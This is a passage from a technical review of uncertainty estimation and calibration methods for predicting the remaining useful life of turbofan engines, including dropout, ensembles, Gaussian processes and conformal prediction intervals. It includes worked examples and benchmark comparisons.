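where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over weights drawn from q. The KL term keeps the weights near the prior and the other term rewards a good fit. At each step, a program draws every weight as m + s × (a random Gaussian number), calculates the loss on some of the data, and adjusts m and s. To make a prediction, it draws complete sets of weights repeatedly and runs the network once with each.

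Each weight now needs two parameters, so the network Basora and colleagues used grew from about 187,000 parameters to 374,000. Training took 6.8 to 20.6 hours per run, depending on how the program sampled the weights.

Independent Gaussians also cannot represent weights that matter only in combination. For example, the data may determine only the sum of two weights, so that raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. In large networks, random draws also make training erratic because almost none lie near the centre of the distribution. When 187,000 weights each vary with a standard deviation of s, a typical draw lies about √187,000 × s, or 432s, from the centre. A variant called the radial network rescales each draw so that many fall close to the centre, and it was the quickest of the three variational methods in the benchmark. Finally, someone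 has to choose the prior, and engineers have no experience in judging which weights are plausible.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training. It runs the same readings through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the spread of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. Basora and colleagues used 100 runs per prediction. Under certain assumptions, the procedure is a form of variational inference in which each weight takes either its trained value or zero.

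Programmers can add Monte Carlo dropout to almost any network with a few lines of code, which explains much of its popularity. Training took 6.2 hours per run in the benchmark. The main weakness is that the spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate, p, the probability of switching a unit off. For a single layer with fixed weights, the variance of the output is proportional to p/(1 − p). Basora and colleagues settled on a rate of 0.24 for N-CMAPSS, while Biggio, Wieland and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors*, chose 0.46 for a different network on part of the same dataset. With the same weights, moving from 0.24 to 0.46 would multiply the variance by about 2.7. In practice, training adjusts the weights to the rate, so the effect will differ, but the uncertainty estimate can still depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the engine.

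A rate fixed in advance also stays the same as training records accumulate, whereas epistemic uncertainty should fall. Both teams chose the rate that gave the best likelihood on validation data, so it depends on the data only indirectly. For these reasons, some researchers argue that the method is not really Bayesian.

Whether Monte Carlo dropout can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the version. Nemani and colleagues rate it as unable to do so, but they mean ordinary dropout, which gives only the spread between runs, perhaps with a constant added for noise. Basora and colleagues recommend dropout for distinguishing the two, but their networks also output a variance, so each run gives its own estimate of the noise. Biggio and colleagues also gave their networks a variance output.

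### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's estimate is the average of the means. Training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. The networks should agree where data from the training engines leave little room for different answers, and may diverge where the data leave a lot. The same randomness made the explanations of two LSTMs differ after retraining, but an ensemble uses the differences between its networks to estimate uncertainty.

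*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. The usual objection to ensembles is that five networks need five times the training and storage of one. In the benchmark, however, an ensemble of five takes only slightly longer to train than Monte Carlo dropout or the radial network.

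| Method | Adjustable numbers | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 187,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 187,000 | 6.2 hours |
| Variational inference, radial | 374,000 | 6.8 hours |
| Deep ensemble of five | 935,000 | about 7 hours (5 × 1.4) |
| Variational inference, slowest version | 374,000 | 20.6 hours |

An ensemble also needs only five runs of a network per prediction, against 100 for dropout.

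An ensemble's weakness is that agreement between its networks proves little if they are too alike. All five share a design and were trained on the same engines, so they can all learn the same misleading pattern and agree on a wrong answer. Basora and colleagues chose not to split their ensembles' uncertainty into two parts because they thought five identically designed networks were too similar for the spread between them to mean much.

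### Gaussian processes, alone and inside networks

Gaussian process regression, which engineers used for battery prognostics before deep learning, takes a different approach. It has no layers of weights. It assumes that similar readings have similar RULs, and measures similarity with a function called a kernel, commonly

k(x, x′) = σf² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two sets of readings, l is the distance over which similarity fades, and σf is the standard deviation of the RUL before the model has seen any data. For a new engine with readings x\*, the method gives

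mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σn²I)⁻¹ y and variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σn²I)⁻¹ k\*,

where y holds the training RULs, K the similarities between all pairs of training points, k\* the similarities between the new engine and each training point, and σn the noise. I is the identity matrix. The variance here is the epistemic part, and σn² is the aleatoric part.

Suppose σf = 30 flights, σn = 6 and there is a single training point. For a new engine with identical readings, the epistemic standard deviation is 5.9 flights. At a distance of l it is 24.1, and at 3l it is back to 30, as if there were no training data. This growth with distance from the training data follows from the formula, whereas in an ensemble or a dropout network it depends on how training turns out. But the standard deviation can never exceed 30, even if the true error keeps growing as engines differ more from the training data. It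 is also only as good as the kernel's measure of similarity.

The basic method needs too much computation and memory for most engine data. The matrix K has a row and a column for each training point, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of points. For the 238,182 windows in the benchmark, K would have about 57 billion entries and take up about 450 gigabytes. Nemani and colleagues consider the method efficient only below about 5,000 points and ten inputs, and each benchmark window has 540 inputs.

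Biggio and colleagues tested three ways around this on N-CMAPSS, with six engines for training and three for testing. A sparse Gaussian process summarises the data with a few hundred representative points and inverts only the matrix for those points. A deep Gaussian process stacks several Gaussian processes in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as inputs, so it can learn more complicated relationships than one kernel allows. A deep sigma-point process is a similar stack with a different training objective, designed to reduce overconfidence. The sparse model had a root-mean-square error of 8.7 flights, both deep models about 7.4, and a network with Monte Carlo dropout 7.3. The deep sigma-point process typically gave the true RUL about three times the probability density that the dropout network did, so its distributions were better even though its point estimates were not. This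 ranking is tentative because there were only three test engines.

Another option is to let an ordinary network condense the readings into features and then apply a Gaussian process to the features. This can fail if the network maps an unfamiliar engine to almost the same features as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. The Gaussian process then gives a small variance because the features are close to its training data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to prevent this by approximately preserving distances, so that the distance between any two engines' features stays between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between their readings. Connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged help to maintain the lower limit. To maintain the upper limit, a program calculates ‖W‖₂, the most that each layer's weight matrix W can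 stretch any input. Whenever ‖W‖₂ exceeds a chosen value γ, the program replaces W with γW/‖W‖₂.

The method needs only one run per prediction. A small γ preserves distances but reduces accuracy, and a large one does the reverse, so an engineer has to find a compromise. Nemani and colleagues add that such methods typically cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and that some comparisons have found them less well calibrated than ensembles.

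### Splitting the total variance

When several networks each give a mean and a variance, a short calculation divides the total uncertainty into two parts. Let network m predict a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and give all the networks equal weight. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Var(y) = E[y²] − (E[y])².

For network m alone, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over all the networks gives

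E[y²] = average(σₘ²) + average(μₘ²) and E[y] = average(μₘ).

Substituting these into the definition gives

Var(y) = average(σₘ²) + [average(μₘ²) − (average μₘ)²].

The bracket is the variance of the predicted means. The total variance is therefore the average predicted variance, which researchers take as the aleatoric part, plus the variance of the means, which they take as the epistemic part. The same formula works for Bayesian networks and dropout if each run is treated as one network.

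Suppose five networks predict 38, 42, 40, 45 and 35 flights for the engine at the gate, each with a standard deviation of 6.

- The aleatoric part is the average variance, 6² = 36.
- The average of the means is 40. The networks differ from it by −2, 2, 0, 5 and −5, and the squares of these add up to 58. Dividing by five gives an epistemic part of 11.6.
- The total variance is 47.6, so the standard deviation is 6.9.
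- The 95 per cent interval is 40 ± 1.96 × 6.9, or about 26.5 to 53.5 flights.

Only the variances add. Adding the standard deviations, 6 and 3.4, would give 9.4, which is too large. Even if more training records removed the epistemic part completely, the interval would narrow only from ±13.5 to ±11.8 flights.

Now suppose the networks predict 32, 46, 36, 48 and 38 flights for an engine with a rare fan fault, each with a standard deviation of 3. The average is again 40 and the total standard deviation is 6.8, so the planner sees almost the same interval. But 36.8 of the total variance of 45.8 is epistemic, so records of more fan failures could shrink the interval by more than half.

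Five networks give only a rough measure of how much estimates vary between retrained networks. If those estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, the five in the example with 11.6 are compatible with a true epistemic standard deviation of anywhere from about 2.3 to 10.9 flights. At the upper end, the total standard deviation would be 12.5 instead of 6.9. The prediction interval also assumes that a single Gaussian describes the combined prediction, an assumption that would fail if the networks' estimates split into two distant groups.

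### Whether the two parts can be separated in practice

The algebra is exact, but the two terms do not necessarily measure noise and ignorance. Each network learned its variance from limited data, so the variance estimate has its own epistemic error. The networks also share one design and one set of sensors, so the spread between them omits any error they all make. Nemani and colleagues think a clean separation may be possible only where the two sources of uncertainty do not interact in complicated ways.

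Results on simulated engines give some reason for doubt. Basora and colleagues split the uncertainty for two N-CMAPSS engines, one hard to predict and one easy, and the aleatoric part dominated in both, especially with the Bayesian networks. It shrank as the engines approached failure, while the epistemic part stayed fairly constant. With only 33 training engines, one would expect the epistemic part to make up more of the total. A likely reason it doesn't is that the variational loss treats all the windows as independent, so the estimated uncertainty in the weights is far smaller than 33 engines can justify. The team also tuned the methods on validation windows drawn at random from the same engines, which favours settings that suit engines already in the training data.

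The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is hard to check, because failure records show when an engine failed but not how much of the spread in failure times was unavoidable. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that existing datasets do not include the true aleatoric uncertainty. It could test the accuracy of its own separation on only two of its datasets, where that value was known. With simulated engines, researchers could measure the spread directly by running the simulator many times from the same state of wear, with different noise and future flights.

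Other methods calculate the epistemic part by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total, so any error in the aleatoric estimate carries over to the epistemic one. In the example with a total variance of 47.6, overestimating the aleatoric part by 11 per cent, as 40 instead of 36, would cut the epistemic part by a third, from 11.6 to 7.6. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* states that its subtraction assumes the two parts add up to the total. It also tests measures that work differently, such as taking disagreement among the nearest training examples as aleatoric uncertainty and distance from them as epistemic. *probly* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, reports that some of the papers introducing those methods define no measure of the two kinds, so it had to assume one. A comparison of how well methods separate the two therefore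 depends partly on measures that the methods' inventors did not choose.

Errors in the split can also make the total wrong. *CLEAR* (2025) observes that most work adds the two parts in equal proportion, although a model may underestimate one and overestimate the other. For example, if a model's aleatoric half-widths are half as large as they should be and its epistemic ones are twice as large, their sum is too small where the correct aleatoric half-width is more than twice the correct epistemic one, and too large where it is less than twice.

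| Engine | Stated half-width | Correct half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings, common fault | 6 + 2 = 8 flights | 12 + 1 = 13 flights |
| Clean readings, rare fault | 2 + 10 = 12 flights | 4 + 5 = 9 flights |

Multiplying every interval by the same factor cannot correct this, because one interval needs to be wider and the other narrower. *CLEAR* therefore adjusts the ratio between the two parts as well as the overall width. This can improve the intervals, but either part may still be wrong even when the intervals are good.

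For now, a maintainer has more reason to rely on the total uncertainty than on its split into epistemic and aleatoric parts, because engineers can compare the total with recorded failures. The split can still suggest what to do next, and engineers can test that suggestion by adding engines with a certain fault to the training data. The epistemic part for that fault should then fall while the aleatoric part stays about the same. If neither changes, the label "epistemic" was probably wrong.

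### How few models report uncertainty

Most published models do not estimate uncertainty at all. In their August 2026 review of 212 studies of physics-informed models, Braun and colleagues found that the "vast majority" give only deterministic predictions, single answers with no measure of uncertainty. The review includes fault detection and diagnosis and leaves out purely data-driven networks, so its finding is not a rate for RUL models in general. But the developers of physics-informed models set out to make them more dependable than ordinary networks.

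The exceptions include two battery models. Najera-Flores and colleagues made part of their network Bayesian, sampled it repeatedly to produce a range of future capacity curves, and read a remaining life from each. He and colleagues used a network to set the average rate of wear in a Wiener process, a standard model of random drift, which yields a full distribution of lifetimes.

Purely data-driven work has a similar gap. In 2021, Biggio and colleagues wrote that most physics-based prognostic methods quantify their uncertainty, but few data-driven ones do. Two years later, Basora and colleagues found that most studies applying Bayesian deep learning to prognostics tested only one method and often ignored the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

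A likely reason researchers leave out uncertainty estimates is that they compete on root-mean-square error, which a model can minimise without reporting any uncertainty. Computation is unlikely to be the main reason, since a variance output adds almost none to a network and the benchmark's version trained in under an hour and a half.

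## Calibration and guaranteed coverage

A network's uncertainty estimates can be wrong. If it gives 95 per cent intervals such as 40 ± 13 flights, and one engine in four fails outside them, a planner who trusts the intervals takes five times the risk they expect. Engineers can find such errors by comparing many predictions with recorded failures. Under certain conditions, they can also set the width of the intervals to provably guarantee how often the intervals contain the true RUL.

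### Calibrated but useless

If a calibrated model gives each engine in a group a 10 per cent chance of failing within 30 flights, about one in ten should fail in that time. Basora and colleagues measure sharpness, the narrowness of the predictive distributions, as the square root of the average predicted variance, in flights.

Two perfectly calibrated models can give the same engine different chances of failure. Suppose ten engines in a fleet of 100 will fail before the next maintenance slot. Model A gives every engine a 10 per cent chance of failure. Model B gives 20 engines a 40 per cent chance, and eight of them fail. It gives the other 80 a 2.5 per cent chance, and two of them fail.

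As in the earlier example, suppose a failure in service costs ten times as much as removing an engine. With model A, the planner has no reason to treat one engine differently from another. Removing all 100 costs 100 units, and so does leaving them all in service and accepting ten failures. With model B, the planner removes the 20 high-risk engines for 20 units and accepts two failures among the rest for another 20, for a total of 40. Model A saves nothing, because anyone who knew the fleet's average failure rate could have made the same predictions.

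### Drawing a calibration curve

Nemani and colleagues describe how to check calibration in three steps. An engineer chooses several confidence levels, calculates the share of test cases in which the true value falls inside the interval at each level, and plots the observed shares against the stated ones. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

| Stated level | Engines inside the interval | Observed coverage | Gap |
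|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84 | 42% | 8 points |
| 80% | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 164 | 82% | 8 points |
| 95% | 180 | 90% | 5 points |

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident and its intervals are too narrow. An underconfident model's intervals are too wide, as in a toy example from Nemani and colleagues where 90 per cent intervals contain 95 per cent of the points.

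Calibration error summarizes the curve in one number. Nemani and colleagues average the gaps, which gives 0.078 for this table. Basora and colleagues take the root mean square of the gaps, which gives 0.080 because it puts more weight on large gaps.

A calibration curve based on two-sided intervals can miss a dangerous bias. Suppose 95 engines in 100 fail inside their 95 per cent intervals, and the other five all fail before the lower limit. Coverage is right, but a planner who relied on the lower limit would be wrong five times in 100 instead of the expected two or three. Basora and colleagues avoid this by using one-sided levels. For each probability p, they count how often the true RUL was no greater than the value the model gave for p.

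Calibration also differs from the ability to rank predictions by reliability. To test the ranking, an engineer sorts the predictions by their stated variance, discards the most uncertain few per cent, recalculates the error on the rest, and repeats. The error should fall steadily. If the variances are unrelated to the errors, it will stay about the same. All six methods that Basora and colleagues compared passed this test, with no significant difference between them. But multiplying every variance by ten would ruin a model's calibration without changing this result.

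### A score for the whole distribution

Researchers often want a single score for both accuracy and calibration, and they usually choose the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which a mean-and-variance network also minimises in training. A lower NLL is better, and in the long run no other distribution scores lower than the true one. When two models are both wrong, however, the more cautious one tends to score better.

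To see why, suppose the errors are Gaussian with a true standard deviation of s, and the model states σ. Leaving out a constant, the average score is

ln σ + s² / (2σ²).

This is lowest when σ = s. The penalty for other values is lopsided.

| Stated standard deviation | Added to the best possible score |
|---|---|
| One third of the true value | 2.90 |
| Half the true value | 0.81 |
| Correct | 0 |
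| Twice the true value | 0.32 |
| Three times the true value | 0.65 |

Intervals that are too narrow by a factor of two incur about two and a half times the penalty of intervals that are too wide by the same factor. For a factor of three, the ratio is more than four. This weighting may suit a safety engineer, but wide intervals lead a planner to remove engines too early. A few engines with confident, badly wrong predictions can also dominate the average penalty.

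### Measures that follow an engine to failure

RUL predictions should improve as an engine wears out, but calibration error and NLL do not show whether they do. Nemani and colleagues describe four measures designed for this. Two of these are the prognostic horizon and alpha-lambda accuracy. The prognostic horizon is how long before failure a prediction first falls within a fixed distance, α, of the true RUL. Alpha-lambda accuracy is a pass-or-fail test of the prediction at a chosen moment, λ, and the permitted error shrinks as failure approaches.

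| Flight | True RUL | Predicted RUL | Within 10 flights | Within 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 104 | No | No |
| 150 | 50 | 58 | Yes | Yes |
| 180 | 20 | 26 | Yes | No |

With α set at 10 flights, the prognostic horizon is 50 flights, which leaves plenty of time to order parts. But the model fails the alpha-lambda test at flight 180, because an error of six flights is too large when only 20 remain. Relative accuracy, which is one minus the error as a share of the true RUL, falls from 0.84 to 0.70 between the last two checks even though the error shrinks. Convergence, the remaining measure, is how quickly the other three improve.

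When a model predicts a distribution, the engineer can require that at least a minimum probability, β, lie inside the permitted band. At flight 180, where the band runs from 16 to 24 flights, a Gaussian prediction with a mean of 26 flights and a standard deviation of 4 has about 30 per cent of its probability inside the band, so it fails the requirement if β is 0.5.

These measures are more useful for planning than a single average error, but they do not replace a calibration check. A model that put all its probability on one value would pass whenever that value fell inside the band, even though such certainty was unjustified. The horizon also starts at the first prediction inside the band, which may be luck if later predictions drift out of it.

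### Six methods on 21 engines

In 2023, Basora and colleagues used several of these measures to compare six methods on the first five sets of N-CMAPSS, with 33 engines for development and 21 for testing. Flipout and local reparameterisation, in the table, are two ways of drawing a Bayesian network's random weights during training. The figures are averages over several training runs.

| Method | Error (flights) | Calibration error | Sharpness (flights) | NLL |
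|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.2 | 0.063 | 10.7 | 2.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.5 | 0.071 | 11.3 | 2.40 |
| Mean and variance | 8.3 | 0.049 | 8.7 | 2.52 |
| Bayesian, radial | 8.6 | 0.051 | 9.5 | 3.18 |
| Bayesian, local reparameterisation | 8.6 | 0.076 | 9.0 | 4.55 |
| Bayesian, Flipout | 8.2 | 0.089 | 8.6 | 5.01 |

No method was best overall, and their errors differed by less than half a flight. Deep ensembles had the best NLL but the second-widest distributions, while Flipout had the narrowest distributions but the worst calibration. The simple mean-and-variance network was among the best calibrated and took the least compute to train. Its lead over the radial network was much smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.015 for both.

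Flipout's results show why average width is a poor guide to calibration. Its typical stated spread, 8.6 flights, is close to its typical error of 8.2, yet its calibration curve shows overconfidence. This is probably because Flipout gave wide distributions to engines it predicted well and narrow ones to engines it predicted badly. One test engine accounted for much of the poor NLL of Flipout and local reparameterisation. Basora and colleagues suggest that this engine's wear resembled that of a training engine that had lasted a different number of flights.

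The overall calibration errors also hide larger errors for some groups of engines. Averaged over the six methods, predictions were least accurate for engines with fan faults, with an error of 11.4 flights, but they were best calibrated for those engines, with a calibration error of 0.034, because the networks gave them suitably wide distributions. On the two sets with wear in both turbines, prediction errors were only about 8 flights, but calibration errors were 0.138 and 0.132. Engines whose wear went beyond the training range were among the worst calibrated.

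Calibration also varied with flight length. The Bayesian and mean-and-variance networks were very well calibrated on short-haul engines but far too confident on long-haul ones, even though long-haul flights made up 62 per cent of the training windows. Dropout and ensembles were underconfident on short-haul engines. An airline choosing between these methods would therefore need to know which routes its engines fly, because the overall ranking could be misleading.

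Late in the equipment's life, when maintainers most need a sound interval, the prediction errors fell and the distributions narrowed. But the calibration errors of the Bayesian networks rose sharply just before failure. Basora and colleagues added this finding to the abstract of the 2025 journal version.

The test set is too small to support a firm ranking, because its 144,015 windows come from only 21 engines. If each engine's windows were all covered or all missed together, a perfectly calibrated model's observed coverage at the 90 per cent level would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points (√(0.9 × 0.1/21)). The published margins reflect only how results vary when the networks are retrained, not how they would vary with 21 other engines.

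Newer error figures on N-CMAPSS are hard to compare with these. Studies cap RUL differently, and Cheng and Miao found that the reported results also depend on which flight stage is used and how the readings are downsampled. Their benchmark keeps only the cruise stage, at its original time resolution.

### Coverage on real engines, and some doubtful claims

Barry-Straume and colleagues tested intervals on real engines in 2026. Their networks predicted turbine gas temperature, which rises with wear, instead of RUL. They trained and validated the networks on 122 engines and tested them on six others. All the intervals were meant to contain about 95 per cent of the true temperatures.

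| Method | Average width | Overall coverage | Take-off | Climb | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.6°C | 96% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 6.8°C | 35% | 26% | 35% | 56% |
| Mean and variance | 37.1°C | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Network that outputs the two limits | 39.7°C | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Constant width, from held-out errors | 32.2°C | 94% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

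The ensemble had the smallest average error, 6.1°C, but by far the worst coverage. Its ten networks made similar predictions, so its intervals were much narrower than its errors. Neither good accuracy nor an ensemble's reputation therefore guarantees good calibration.

Dropout's coverage of 53 per cent at take-off is the most worrying figure, given 96 per cent overall. But the overall and phase figures cannot all describe the same intervals, because the constant-width method covered 94 per cent overall and at least 99 per cent in every phase. The phase results probably come from separately fitted models. They still show that a method with good overall coverage in one test can miss almost half the time in another.

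*Toward accurate RUL and SoH estimation using reinforced graph-based physics-informed neural networks* (2025) draws 95 per cent bands around its predictions for C-MAPSS engines. The paper acknowledges that the bands come only from the spread between networks trained with different random seeds, yet it treats their narrowing near failure as a sign of higher reliability. That claim needs a second look, because the ensemble on real engines also had narrow intervals, and most of them did not contain the true value.

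*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* reports that its 95 per cent intervals contained the true RUL in 93.5 to 95.2 per cent of cases. On FD001, however, its average stated standard deviation is 8.4 flights and its best root-mean-square error is 16.2. A 95 per cent interval based on a standard deviation of 8.4 extends 16.5 flights either side of the prediction. If the errors were Gaussian, only about 69 per cent would fall within that range. Wider intervals for harder engines could explain part of the gap between this figure and the reported coverage, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

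### Recalibration

When a model's curve lies off the diagonal, engineers can often correct it without retraining the network. The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one factor, c. Let z be an engine's error divided by its stated standard deviation. The average NLL after the correction is

ln c + (average of z²) / (2c²), plus a constant,

which is lowest when c² equals the average of z². If that average is 2.25, then c = 1.5, and an interval of ±13 flights becomes ±19.5.

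Isotonic regression is more flexible and learns a rising curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. In the example with 200 engines, the 95 per cent intervals contained 90 per cent of the true values, so a planner who wants 90 per cent coverage should use the 95 per cent intervals.

Both corrections require engines that the network did not train on, because its errors on training engines are misleadingly small. Nemani and colleagues say such methods usually need a set 20 to 50 per cent the size of the training set, and that this much data may not be available. For the 33 development engines in the benchmark, that would mean about 7 to 16 engines. With ten engines, observed coverage can change only in steps of ten percentage points, so a fitted curve would mostly reflect chance. Holding engines back for recalibration also leaves the network fewer to learn from.

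Nor can a single factor help a network that is too confident about long-haul engines and too cautious about short-haul ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction also uses held-out engines, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, and its guarantee holds even for small samples. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, believed they were the first to apply conformal prediction to RUL. A version that counts each engine once works as follows.

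1. Divide the run-to-failure engines at random into a training set and a calibration set of n engines.
2. Train the network on the training set and fix its weights.
3. For each calibration engine, choose one moment of its life at random and calculate the residual, which is the difference between the true and predicted RUL, ignoring the sign.
4. Choose a permitted miss rate, α, such as 0.1 for 90 per cent intervals. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the kth smallest residual.
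5. For a new engine, report the predicted RUL ± q.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of a set of values does not depend on their order. The network was fixed before it processed data from the calibration engines or the new engine. The n calibration residuals and the new engine's unknown residual are therefore exchangeable if the new engine comes from the same population as the calibration engines and engineers check it at a moment chosen in the same way.

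If all n + 1 residuals are sorted from smallest to largest and none are tied, the new one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. It is no larger than q exactly when it takes one of the first k places, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this probability is at least 1 − α, and ties can only increase it.

With 19 calibration engines and a target of 90 per cent, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the three largest residuals are 17, 21 and 34 flights. The 18th smallest is then 21, so the engine at the gate, with a predicted RUL of 40, gets an interval of 19 to 61 flights. The chance that this interval contains the true value is 18/20, or exactly 90 per cent.

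For 95 per cent, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so q is the largest residual and the interval runs from 6 to 74 flights. The width for the whole fleet therefore depends on the one calibration engine with the largest residual. With 18 engines, k would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th residual, so the method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage only with an infinitely wide interval. In general, a finite interval requires n to be at least 1/α − 1.

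| Coverage | Fewest calibration engines |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A planner who cares only about early failures can use the same method to get a lower limit on RUL. The residual is then the signed difference, predicted RUL minus true RUL, and the limit is the prediction minus q.

The guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate. A program that predicted 100 flights for every engine would still get valid intervals, but they would be very wide. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) points out that a model closer to the truth gives narrower intervals at the same coverage. Engineers therefore need to report width as well as coverage.

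### The airline's own calibration set

The 90 per cent figure is an average over all the calibration sets an airline might have drawn. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals for patients, distinguishes this expected coverage from the coverage a researcher gets with the data from their one study.

With 19 calibration engines, true coverage falls below 80 per cent if at least 18 of the 19 residuals are among the smallest 80 per cent for the fleet. The chance of this is 19 × 0.8¹⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁹, or about 8 per cent. So roughly one airline in twelve that followed the method correctly would have "90 per cent" intervals that miss more than one engine in five, and it could not tell this from the calibration set. With 199 engines, the chance of coverage below 80 per cent is less than 1 in 1,000.

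### Intervals that vary in width

The basic method gives every engine the same interval width, which is a serious weakness for RUL. Suppose a quarter of the engines are close to failure and their prediction errors have a standard deviation of 5 flights, compared with 20 for the rest. With plenty of calibration engines, 90 per cent coverage requires a q of about 30. An engine predicted to have 15 flights left then gets an interval from 0 to 45, when ±8 would be enough for 90 per cent coverage. The interval contains the true RUL nearly every time for engines near failure, but only about 87 per cent of the time for the others.

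Javanmardi and Hüllermeier tested two remedies. In one, they trained a second model to predict the size of the error. They divided each calibration residual by its predicted error, then multiplied q by the predicted error for the new engine. If that predicted error is 4 flights and q is 2, the interval is ±8 flights.

The other remedy, conformalised quantile regression, trains networks to output a low and a high quantile of the RUL. For the 90 per cent quantile, the loss function penalises each flight of underestimation nine times as heavily as each flight of overestimation, which pushes the output up until about 90 per cent of true values lie below it. The residual is the distance by which the true RUL falls outside the two limits, and is negative if the RUL falls inside them. The method then moves both limits outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. The same ranking proof applies to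 both remedies, because it holds for any score that treats all the engines alike.

They tried these methods on all four C-MAPSS subsets, with a convolutional network and with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. They capped the RUL at 125 flights and set aside 10 per cent of the training engines for calibration, keeping each engine's readings together. They repeated the experiment with 15 random splits and tested coverage levels of 75, 80, 85 and 90 per cent on the last recorded reading of each test engine. Quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals on average. Scaling by the expected error often helped, especially on the subsets with six operating conditions. A weighted version, which gives more influence to calibration readings taken at a similar age, had the best average coverage. The convolutional network gave narrower intervals than gradient boosting because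 its predictions were better.

Later work has mostly tried to improve how interval width varies and how the methods behave when engines are not exchangeable. *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (2026) combines quantile regression in a recurrent network with conformal calibration to make coverage more stable. *A General Data-Driven Framework for Remaining Useful Life* criticises earlier conformal methods on both counts and reports better intervals on C-MAPSS. Moscato (2025), in *A Robust Conformal Framework for IoT-Based Predictive Maintenance*, recommends weighting where exchangeability fails and resampling the data where noise is heavy.

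Conformal calibration made one network's intervals for bearings much wider. *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction* argues that this corrected severe overconfidence and should not count simply as a loss of sharpness. That seems right, since the narrow intervals had been wrong. The bearings with the most irregular wear needed the widest intervals, so the widths also gave the maintainer some indication of which predictions were difficult.

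### Windows are not separate cases

The coverage proof requires exchangeable cases, and windows from the same engine do not qualify because their errors tend to be correlated. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's calibration set nonetheless included every recorded time step of each engine's life.

On FD001, 10 per cent of the training engines is ten engines. Suppose each supplies 200 readings and, in the extreme case, all the readings from one engine have the same residual. The formula treats these as 2,000 cases. For 99 per cent coverage it selects the 1,981st smallest residual, which belongs to the worst of the ten engines. The probability that a new engine's residual is no larger than this is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. No choice of α could raise the true coverage above that, although the formula can produce an interval labelled 99.9 per cent. Residuals from a real engine vary, so the loss of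 coverage will be smaller, but a large number of windows can still make ten engines seem like enough data.

The calibration records also differed from the test records in that they ran to failure, while the test records stopped earlier. Engineers can fix this mismatch by choosing one moment from each calibration engine's record the same way maintainers will choose theirs.

The number of engines limits training in the same way. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) treats each complete run to failure as one case and derives a bound on prediction error proportional to p/n, where p measures model complexity and n is the number of runs. It also proves that no method can improve on this rate in general. Doubling the number of engines halves p/n, but recording the same engines twice as often leaves it unchanged.

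The paper also notes that industrial records are often right-censored, meaning the operator removed the machine before it failed. An engine removed early has no known failure time and so no residual. If an airline leaves such engines out, its calibration set contains only engines that failed despite maintenance. These may have worn out unusually fast, in which case they are not exchangeable with the rest of the fleet.

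Maintainers usually want a new estimate after every flight. *Robust uncertainty quantification for online remaining useful life* (2025) offers conformal intervals for this setting that work with any RUL model. But a 90 per cent chance that the interval is right at any one moment does not guarantee a 90 per cent chance that the intervals are right throughout an engine's life. To get that guarantee, engineers can use each calibration engine's largest residual over its whole life as its single score. The same proof still applies, but the intervals are wider.

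### An average guarantee and a particular engine

Even with the right cases, the 90 per cent guarantee applies to coverage averaged over the whole population (marginal coverage), not to coverage among engines with the same readings as the one at the gate (conditional coverage). Barry-Straume and colleagues make this point about conformal methods and warn that clustering by engine or fleet can invalidate even the average guarantee.

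Researchers easily mistake coverage across all the test data for coverage at each stage of a component's life. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) used a Gaussian process instead of a conformal method, and checked its 95 per cent intervals by counting coverage over all the test windows in each of three scenarios. It concludes from this that the intervals are accurate at each stage of the compressor's life. Showing that would require a separate count for each stage, because in a pooled count, intervals that are too wide in early life can offset ones that are too narrow near failure.

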